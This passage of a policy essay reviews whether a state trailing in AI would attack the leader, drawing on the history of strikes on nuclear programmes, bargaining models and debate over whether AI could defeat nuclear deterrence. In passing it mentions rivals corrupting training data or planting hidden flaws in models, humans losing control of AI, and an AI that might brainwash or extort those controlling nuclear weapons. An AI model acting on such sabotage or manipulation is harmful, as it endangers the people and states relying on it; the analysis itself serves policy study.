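Weaker states have also wanted to attack and usually looked for a partner. Egypt had plans in 1967 to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility. Libya hoped to strike it after the Osiraq raid and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither showed much interest. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. One of India's worries was that "the international community would condemn us". Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed by a wide margin. States like Libya are the closest match for an outsider in the AI race, and the record suggests that when they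 fear a rival, they ask for help far more often than they attack.

The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during their 1969 border crisis, five years after the first Chinese nuclear test, but did not attack. This is the only case in this record of a superpower's government seriously considering such a strike against a rival that already had the bomb.

| Case | Attacker's relative strength | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Perceived threat | Attack? |
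|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Stronger in the air, probably nuclear-armed | No | A bomb in the hands of a past enemy | Yes |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Stronger, probably nuclear-armed | No | A secret reactor in a hostile neighbour | Yes |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Far stronger | No | Uranium close to weapons grade | Yes |
| United States and Soviet Union, late 1940s | Nuclear monopoly, weaker on land in Europe | Not before August 1949 | Loss of the monopoly | No |
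| United States and China, early 1960s | Far stronger | No | A fifth nuclear power | No |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Stronger | Yes, on a small scale | Border fighting with a new nuclear power | No |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Far stronger | Unlikely | A bomb in an unpredictable state | No |

### Statistical studies of nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what makes states target another country's nuclear programme. They collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a country without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included a leader authorising a strike that never happened, asking another country to help with one, or arguing for one in private. Three things made a programme more likely to be a target: earlier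 violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and divergent foreign policy interests. Fox and colleagues later reran the original code on the same data and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

The study found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seems to deter attackers. Every target in the data lacked nuclear weapons, so the finding cannot show that a government would ignore the threat of nuclear retaliation. It is also hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's account of China, North Korea and Kahuta, where worries about the consequences of a strike or condemnation contributed to the decision not to attack. This may be partly because the data include plans as well as attacks. A government can consider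 a strike for months despite the expected retaliation and then abandon the plan because of it.

For AI, the three factors point more towards an American attack on China than a Chinese attack on the United States. Two of them apply in both directions, because the countries fought each other in Korea, though more than 70 years ago, and their foreign policies diverge. The third, an autocratic target, applies only to an attack on China. It is weak evidence, since a Chinese government might fear American power whether or not the United States is a democracy.

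*Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) examines the initial balance of power. It starts from Fearon and Powell's bargaining model, in which war follows if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift in power, and c and δ are defined as in the previous section. The left side measures the size of the shift, and the initial balance does not appear on the right, so in this model a shift of a given size is equally dangerous whether the two states start out equal or very unequal.

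Schub changes this by adding two assumptions. The first is that losses from war depend on the opponent, since a state loses less in beating a weak opponent than a strong one. The second is that leaders dislike gambling. A war's outcome is most uncertain when the two sides are evenly matched, so cautious leaders will accept a larger decline before fighting an equal than before fighting a weak state. Both assumptions make a dominant state facing a weak but rising one the most likely attacker. The leading state in the previous section's example could tolerate greater losses from war, and in Schub's version it would also lose less, provided its rival is weak.

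Schub's *Unfair Fights*, an early poster of the work, tests the idea on 113 episodes in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear programme, and on 16 major shifts in power. It uses logistic regression designed for rare events and controls for whether the two states were neighbours, their types of government and how long the shift lasted. It measures strength as the declining state's share of the pair's capabilities, based on military spending. Moving from near equality, as between Egypt and Iraq (0.44), to extreme inequality, as between the United States and Iraq (0.98), raised the probability of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points from a baseline of 16%.

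This result implies that a dominant United States would be more dangerous to a weak country on the verge of a breakthrough than to China, but no country outside those two is close to one. China has a programme worth attacking, but it would be hard to fight. In a poster, Schub draws an encouraging conclusion for the United States and China, because rivals close to equality go to war only over large shifts in power. AGI might cause such a shift, however, if it is as decisive as its enthusiasts expect.

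*Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012), a comparison of nuclear programmes across countries, found that the risk of attack rises as a state approaches the bomb and falls sharply once it has one. A nuclear weapon protects its owner as soon as others believe it works, but an advanced AI system might not do so until its owner had turned it into military power. The most dangerous period could therefore last longer for AI than for the bomb.

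### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

MAIM's supporters have in mind a great power that is falling behind and attacks a stronger one. None of the nuclear cases involves such an attacker. The usual examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, before any rival could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

In 1914, German military leaders believed that Germany could defeat Russia for years to come if Russia fought without allies. But Russia was reforming its army and modernising its railways, and they feared that by 1917 Germany could no longer win a two-front war against Russia and France. The threat came from an alliance as much as from one rising rival. Germany had perhaps the strongest army in Europe and expected to lose that advantage, which makes it more like a leader afraid of being overtaken than a state already behind.

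Historians still dispute whether Germany fought a preventive war in 1914. Fritz Fischer held that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise and insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame. Copeland agrees that a declining Germany brought about the war. Other historians spread the responsibility among several governments and blame miscalculation more than planning. Levy accepts that fear of Russia influenced German decisions, but he would call a war preventive only if the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause it, and he knows of no such war. If he is right, a growing AI gap would be unlikely to start a war without another dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

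Japan is the clearer case of a weaker state attacking a stronger one. Japan was short of raw materials and could not keep up with American economic power. Copeland argues, and Levy agrees, that trade restrictions threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, and that its leaders chose war as the lesser of two evils. Japan was totally defeated. Weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing, because a state that expects to lose gains nothing by losing sooner. Levy calls Japan an important exception to this rule.

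American controls on AI chips resemble the oil embargo on Japan in that both restrict a trailing power's access to something it cannot easily make for itself. The parallel is limited, because Japan's navy could not have sailed for long without imported oil, while China can govern, trade and defend itself without the newest chips. A government would see the two situations as alike only if it believed that AI was about to become decisive.

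Levy uses psychology to explain why leaders take such risks. People tend to accept bigger gambles to avoid losses than to make gains, and political leaders often take excessive risks to keep the position they have. This could apply to a leading state losing its advantage as well as to a trailing rival losing its last chance, so it does not favour either prediction. But it suggests that a government under pressure might attack even when a calculation like the one in the previous section favours waiting.

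Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 shows that overall strength can be a poor guide to which state will attack. Russia was the larger power, but it had not finished the Trans-Siberian Railway and could not yet deploy its full strength in East Asia. Japan feared the railway, the growth of Russia's Pacific fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur, and it attacked while it still had a local advantage. A state that trails its rival in AI might likewise look for a region or a type of weapon in which it is temporarily stronger.

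Many declining states do not fight. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. In 1936 Britain and France did not use force when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, although they were better placed to win then than three years later. Levy attributes British policy largely to an expectation that Germany's advantage would be temporary, as bargaining theory would predict. Acting on that expectation did great harm, and future governments may remember that.

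### Regime type and individual leaders

Schweller (1992) argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war but that no democracy had ever started one. If this rule were reliable, an American attack on China would be less likely than the position of the United States suggests, and a Chinese attack on the United States would be more likely.

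Levy thinks Schweller's claim about democracies is too strong, though he finds it plausible that they are more constrained. Elected leaders suffer the political damage from a war they fight now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, so they have a reason to wait. But Israel, a democracy, went to war against Egypt in 1956 partly for preventive reasons, as Levy and Gochal found in a 2001 study. Egypt had agreed the year before to buy a large quantity of Czech arms. Israel's leaders expected another war in any case and had failed to obtain matching weapons from France or the United States. Levy cautions that the war also had other necessary causes. RAND counts the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which came after Schweller wrote, as another classic preventive attack.

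Democracies also carried out all the peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes described above. Schweller's claim concerns wars, mainly between major powers, so these limited raids do not strictly contradict it, but they make it a poor guide to the middle levels of escalation, such as air strikes on data centres. The target's regime type seems to matter more than the attacker's. Fuhrmann notes that all the strikes he found on states without nuclear weapons were against non-democracies, even though democracies such as Britain, France, India and Australia also built or considered building the bomb. But most of these democracies were friends or allies of the countries strong enough to stop them, so it is hard to tell whether regime type or friendship explains why they were not attacked.

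In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) argues that the beliefs of individual leaders explain the choice of preventive force better than institutions do. The book's case studies use archives to compare leaders, including American presidents from Kennedy to George W. Bush, who faced China, Iraq and North Korea, and Israeli prime ministers such as Begin. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, are an especially useful comparison because the country, the target and the balance of power were almost the same. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and Johnson was president when China tested its bomb.

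According to Georgia Tech, where Whitlark teaches, the research began with the question of why the United States used force against Iraq but not its neighbour Iran, and why Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 but left Iran alone. Leaders' beliefs are one possible answer. Another is that Syria had a single reactor, while Iran had several sites, some of them well protected. By 2025 Israel was willing to attack Iran anyway, under a prime minister who had argued for it for years.

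If leaders' beliefs matter this much, a new president or general secretary could change the risk of an attack more than a shift of several months in the AI gap. A state's position in the race would then be a weak predictor by itself. Beliefs are also hard to observe before an attack, and a scholar who knows that a leader attacked may find hawkish views in the archive that nobody would have considered decisive at the time.

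### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

The peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes involved three attackers (Israel, the United States and, once, Britain) and three targets (Iraq, Syria and Iran). The pattern of strong states attacking weak ones may therefore reflect the Middle East, and one group of allies, more than preventive attack in general. The 113 episodes in Schub's data are not independent either, because the same few rivalries appear in several of them.

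The cases are also a biased sample. If the threat of attack can deter a programme, as Debs and Monteiro argue, the most effective threats don't appear in the data. Schub similarly acknowledges that the balance of power might influence which shifts in power occur at all. Abandoned plans are known only where archives or memoirs reveal them, so American ones are easier to find than Chinese ones. Sabotage, the form of escalation that a trailing rival would find easiest, is the most poorly recorded. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges long before the bombing, but comparable operations elsewhere may still be secret.

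An AI programme is harder to destroy than a reactor. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site, and Fuhrmann thought an attack on Iran much less likely to succeed because it would have to hit about six. American AI development is spread across several companies and many data centres. Bombing some of them would reduce the United States' computing power, but copies of the models could survive elsewhere, and most of the researchers would survive, along with their knowledge. An attacker might go to war and gain only a delay of months. But large data centres take time to replace, and in a close enough race, a delay of months could be valuable.

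Civilian use offers an AI programme only limited protection from attack. Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor under IAEA safeguards, and West German companies were helping to build Bushehr to produce electricity, yet both were attacked. In 2026 Iran struck commercial data centres. Civilian use does make an AI programme harder for rivals to judge, because the same computers can serve office workers and train a system with military uses. Levy expects limited shifts in power to provoke attacks mainly when they cross a recognised military threshold, and AGI development has no such threshold.

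No state has made a peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have both had them for more than 60 years. On past behaviour alone, an open attack by either on the other's AI programme is very unlikely. That inference assumes that each could still retaliate, but much of the argument about AI stems from the fear that one of them might soon lose that ability.

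## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state that can always retaliate has little reason to fear conquest, however far it falls behind in AI, though it might lose influence and allies. But if a rival's AI could find, disable or block its nuclear weapons, the state would have reason to fear for its survival and a much stronger motive to attack while it still could. Goldstein and Salib (2025) therefore argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that AGI's effect on deterrence matters more than which country gets AGI first. They write that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

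The evidence on this question is technical analysis. Analysts can work out what a disarming strike would require, but they cannot tell how likely it is to become possible, because governments keep the details of their nuclear forces secret and nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do.

### The conditions for a disarming strike

Second-strike capability depends less on how many weapons a state has than on how many would survive an attack. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers, and Russia and China also move missiles between hiding places on trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone. Even a poor country can get a great deal of protection this way. James Fearon, whose bargaining theory appeared earlier, points out that North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against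 invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

To defeat nuclear deterrence, an attacker would have to disarm its rival in a single strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things the attacker must achieve at the same time. It must stop the rival from launching on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect the attack. It must find and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy all its silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. It must also overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

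Having to do all this at once makes failure much more likely. If each of the five military tasks had an independent 95% chance of success, the attacker would have only a 77% chance of completing all five. To be 99% sure overall, it would have to be about 99.8% sure of each. Good missile defence would let the attacker miss a few weapons and still succeed. But the policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed with Nikita Lalwani on the podcast 80,000 Hours, notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

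*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how certain of success an attacker must be. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of mounting the strike. Attacking is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is negligible and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 29 when π is 77%, more than 11 when it is 90%, and only about 1 when it is 99%. D plays the same role as the cost of war in the bargaining model. The paper argues that the AGI race lacks this restraint because the winner would dominate its rival in every domain. This assumes that AGI would defeat the rival's second strike, which is the point in dispute.

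The formula also treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure, but strategists disagree about the value of a partial success. On the classic view of mutual assured destruction, an attack that eliminated 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be useless to the United States, because the other 10% would still devastate it. Supporters of "damage limitation" see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy says this view has long been American policy. A government that holds it might be tempted by an AI system that falls well short of what a perfect strike would need.

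### How AI might meet the conditions

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, suggest that AI could lead to a strategic monopoly by making submarines visible, locating mobile launchers or providing an effective shield against missiles. The least speculative of these routes starts with intelligence that states already collect. Winter-Levy says the United States probably gathers more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. AI could search this data for faint traces of a launcher or submarine, and it would help an attacker even if it only narrowed the search area.

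Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Even an intrusion that only delayed a launch order might give the attacker time to destroy weapons it would otherwise have missed.

Pimpale's main argument is that the six conditions have protected deterrence because meeting them was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so a state that tries to defend itself runs out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. If interceptors then cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would become the better investment. Cheaper satellites and underwater drones could also help find the rival's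 forces. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

The numbers do not quite support the conclusion. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make an interceptor as expensive as the missile it stops. Even tenfold looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper components and production. Pimpale gives reasons to expect savings there too, but they would have to be very large for the argument to hold.

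### Fearon's reply

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. The first reason is that thousands of steps would have to go right, and most of them involve sensors, missiles and people that can fail however good the planning is. Replacing the people with automation would only add more hardware and software that could fail.

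The attacker also could not test the plan. An airline can learn from millions of flights, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy trying to prevent it. An AI system could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions that nobody could check. The attacker would therefore not know π in the formula above, and a confident estimate from a very capable system might still be wrong. Cyberattacks are also hard to test. Winter-Levy notes that trying out malware on a rival's real command network could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe a system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty.

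Fearon's third reason is that the defender has many countermeasures, some of them cheap. It can build decoys, hide launchers under netting, move them unpredictably and separate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. None of this requires AGI. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, AI could also help the defender hide its weapons as much as it helps the attacker find them, for example with fake satellite images and underwater drones that imitate submarines. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further than Fearon and argues that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable for any machine, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

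Fearon thinks missile defence is even less likely to succeed. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and missiles that change course are hard to track. Winter-Levy mentions American discussions of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means, and Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

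Fearon concedes that his argument would fail against an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons. He doubts that such a system is possible, and adds that the loss of nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems it would cause.

### Whether countermeasures could keep up

The reply to Fearon is that countermeasures take time, and a state might not complete them soon enough if its rival has much faster AI. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that technology has always advanced slowly enough for states to protect their nuclear forces. It expects this to change once the United States automates military research, which could put it years or decades ahead of its rivals. IAPS says that even a small initial lead could grow rapidly once AI systems start to improve their successors.

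Nuclear forces change slowly. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, note that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. They conclude in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that if AI speeds up science appreciably, a state might be unable to fix its deterrent as fast as a rival finds ways around it. They would prefer to prepare a wide range of weapons, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, though they admit that this could start a dangerous arms race.

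States sometimes adapt too slowly. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better between the 1960s and the 1980s than most people realise, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. This advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, but it shows that a nuclear power can leave a weakness open for years.

But the attacker would face delays too. A new satellite or interceptor design has no military value until factories have built it and forces have learned to use it, and AI would probably speed up design more than production. Rivals would also see thousands of new interceptors or a network of sensors across the oceans long before either was complete. Winter-Levy observes, however, that a sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence could be almost invisible to the other side. The counter-reply is therefore most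 convincing for intelligence analysis and cyberattack, and least convincing for missile defence. Since a disarming strike needs nearly everything to work together, the slowest part should largely determine when it becomes possible. That gives a watchful state with varied forces a good chance of keeping its deterrent, even against a rival with much better AI. Very rapid progress combined with a complacent defender could still open a dangerous gap, and there is no sound basis for putting a number on that risk.

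### Fear in a crisis

Fearon thinks a leader would be unlikely to plan a first strike merely because its chances of success had improved. He worries more about an intense crisis or the first days of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike. A government that doubts its weapons would survive a strike has a reason to launch them first. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to strike even sooner. Such an attack would be preemptive, as defined earlier, rather than preventive, and could happen even if both governments had wanted peace. AI could add to the danger by making a disarming strike somewhat more likely to succeed, even if the odds remained far too poor for a planned attack.

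Some of the measures that protect a deterrent make this kind of war more likely. A frightened state might launch on warning or allow junior commanders to fire. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that such a state might also automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with its "Dead Hand" system, so that an attack on its leaders would not prevent a response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automation might appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea declared in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would trigger a strike "automatically and immediately". These steps make a disarming attack less attractive but also make a false alarm or technical fault more dangerous.

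AI in the command system could further shorten the time for decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, and that AI will leave them less time to question it. The trailing state could therefore start a nuclear war, for example during a crisis over Taiwan, without having decided to attack the leading state's AI programme.

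### Large arsenals, small arsenals and none

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*), and an AI lead would not threaten them equally. Suppose a first strike destroyed 95% of a country's warheads and missile defence stopped 90% of the rest. A state with 1,000 warheads would still land five on average, while a state with 50 would average 0.25, so most likely none would get through. These percentages are invented, but they show why the same technology could leave a large arsenal effective and make a small one nearly useless.

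States with large and varied forces, such as the United States and Russia, therefore have more reason to fear for their rank than for their survival. China has a smaller arsenal, but it includes hundreds of missiles, some of them mobile, and Winter-Levy expects an attack on that scale to overwhelm American missile defences. China would have good reason to fear for its survival only if American AI advanced much faster than China could adapt. This makes a desperate Chinese attack less likely, but China would still have a motive to use force. Nuclear weapons protect a state's most vital interests much better than its wider ambitions, so China could keep its deterrent and still lose a contest over Taiwan.

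A small arsenal is most at risk when its owner keeps it at a few known sites. That owner would have the strongest reason to build more weapons or automate its response, and in a crisis would be under the greatest pressure to fire early. Still, a few well-hidden submarines may be safer than many missiles in places the attacker can find. The attacker must also be willing to risk losing at least one city, because even the best estimate of whether a strike would succeed could be wrong.

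Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from states that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Some of these states have nuclear-armed allies, but Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough for the state making them. A non-nuclear state might therefore doubt that its ally would risk destruction to defend it, particularly against a rival with AGI. Non-nuclear states have the most reason to fear for their independence, but also the least protection against retaliation if they attacked the state leading in AI.

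### When leaders believe in the threat

Governments will respond to a threat of this kind before it is proven. According to GovExec (2018), RAND's 2017 workshops on AI and nuclear risk concluded that the prospect of better AI targeting might lead a rival to consider building more weapons, or even striking first. Pimpale similarly expects the great powers to change their policies before anyone finishes building systems that could disarm them. They might enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, or target the AI and chip industries behind a rival's progress.

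Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, makes the general point that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it arrives. If the trailing state thinks its deterrent will fail in a few years, it has a reason to attack the leading state's AI programme now, while its own nuclear weapons can still discourage a severe response. If the leading state thinks it can disarm its rival, it may see less danger in using force. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, either government could act on the opposite assumption.

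Other beliefs encourage restraint. Mueller notes that leaders tend not to take large risks knowingly when they go to war, and Winter-Levy points out that they can picture a nuclear war much more clearly than life under a rival with AGI. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power AGI would bring. But he doubts that the American government could do much to moderate expectations, because the companies and individuals who shape them have strong reasons to promise investors a revolution.

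## Whether a trailing rival would attack the leader

A state that has fallen behind in AI and fears for its independence has a motive to attack the leader. But it will attack only if it also expects a lasting loss of power, sees that loss coming early enough to act, has some means of stopping the leader's programme, and prefers the risk of war to the future it foresees.

### The case for expecting an attack

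Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if the leader built superintelligence and controlled it, it could dominate every other state, and that if it lost control, the system could threaten everyone. They expect that other states "will not sit by quietly", because rivals would be in danger in either case. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let the leader subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", which would defeat those deterrents as well.

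*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a rival would start with attacks well short of war. After a period of spying, the rival might use insiders or hackers to corrupt training data and make a new model worse. The developer might never find out, because training is unpredictable even without interference. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power stations, then strike data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper considers physical strikes probably unnecessary because milder methods would do enough damage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), its name for this standoff, combines a prediction that rivals would attack if necessary with the hope that the threat would usually persuade the leader to give up its bid for dominance.

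Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions behind an American race, described earlier. A Chinese government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would see an American project as a threat to its survival. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely given how much power, hardware and staff a project would need. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety. People who want to race therefore cannot consistently dismiss the danger of attack. But Katzke and Futerman assume the premises for the sake of argument, so they don't show that an attack is likely.

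*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the most direct prediction. It argues that once AI does most AI research, the state with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. The race then ends in one state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, humans losing control of AI, or the trailing states starting a war. The paper considers war likely if progress is highly predictable or rivals can watch it closely, because the trailing states will at some point realise that waiting means total defeat. It finds the outcome much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research.

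### Would the rival expect to lose its independence?

Oscar Delaney, who reviewed the MAIM debate for IAPS, thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. His main doubts are that nuclear weapons might still protect China and that Chinese officials may struggle to take such futuristic claims seriously. He expects them to take AI more seriously as its effects become more visible.

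In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" rather than a sudden leap, and to reach some fields long before others. If he is right, the leader will not gain all its advantages at once, so the trailing rival will never face an obvious last chance to stop it.

Delaney and Peter Wildeford objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The original MAIM proposal imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the leader could do a decade's work in a year.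 A six-month lead would then amount to five years of progress at the old pace, although the rival could also speed up once it reached the same stage.

Nobody knows whether automated research would bring a tenfold gain, or how quickly a state could turn that gain into military power. Hendrycks and Khoja say that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about recursion. That is a good reason to spy on a rival and prepare to sabotage it, but a weaker reason to attack, because the companies may be wrong and an attack could itself lead to disaster.

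Disbelief in superintelligence could prevent an attack for a time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall and two co-authors expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. This complacency may lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but it also makes preventive war less likely. Rendall and his co-authors think the risk of war would rise sharply if the leader's systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI. Even a nuclear-armed rival might then accept the kind of danger that the United States accepted in the Cuban missile crisis. If they are right, the risk of a Chinese attack could stay low for years and then increase within months, so China's restraint now is weak evidence of how it would behave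 later.

### Would it see the moment coming?

According to Delaney, if AI improves too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. An attack is most plausible if the dangerous phase lasts between a few months and a few years. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of MAIM, argues that recursion could happen within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

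Even with enough time, the rival would have to decide when to act. In a RAND commentary on MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that it will be very hard to know when a rival's AI has become dangerous. Each government would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later added that intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney points out that the leader could exploit this uncertainty by adding computing power and enlarging its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

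Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion is a usable red line, meaning a limit that a rival may not cross without provoking a response. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This example is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but a foreign government may be unable to tell whether people or machines are directing a laboratory's research.

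The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is ambiguity rather than visible progress. Her chapter in Kreps and colleagues compares the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could create even more uncertainty, because governments can count a rival's missiles more easily than they can inspect its code and training data. Kreps would therefore prefer faster progress, with developers publishing enough about their tests and computing power for other governments to follow it. She also hopes AGI itself would help leaders foresee how a rival would react in a crisis.

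Kreps and those who expect a trailing rival to attack describe different causes of war. In bargaining theory's terms, Kreps is worried about private information, which openness can reduce, while *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a commitment problem, which it cannot solve. China would have less reason to attack if it learned that American systems were weaker than it had feared, but learning that the United States was gaining a permanent lead would remove the doubts that had kept it from attacking. Ambiguity is therefore probably the greater danger while progress is gradual, but visible progress would become the greater danger if an intelligence explosion began.

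Miles Brundage, in the same volume, considers speed itself a danger because competing developers cut corners on safety. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short, but governments will have little time to build the openness that Kreps relies on. She also admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by sharing information while its rival hides it.

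### Could it stop the leader's programme?

Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI projects easy to damage. No developer can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. Spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the workplace messaging service Slack. The RAND critics answer that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Both points can be true, because each site may be easy to damage even if there are too many for a small attack to destroy the programme.

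Cyberattacks could reach more sites than missiles, though Rendall et al. find it unclear whether they would do enough. Delaney suggests that China could more cheaply plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to trust those models with military tasks, which would make the lead less useful to them. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the United States and delay its AI by years, but China would have to expect nuclear retaliation for such an attack on the American homeland.

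The leader can reduce the damage from an attack by spreading its training across many sites or hardening its facilities. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem partly to deter an attack. These measures take time and money, and a rival might attack before the leader had finished them. The RAND critics argue that a leader that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it altogether. This gives the rival a reason to strike early, when it has the least evidence that a strike is necessary.

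Critics also argue that the threat of sabotage would fail to deter the leader. Rehman and colleagues reason that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined leader might keep racing, but reply that it would have to divert resources to protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. If the critics are right, MAIM is a worse plan for keeping the peace, and an attack becomes more likely because a rival whose threats had failed would have to carry them out or accept the American lead.

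### Would it accept the risk of war?

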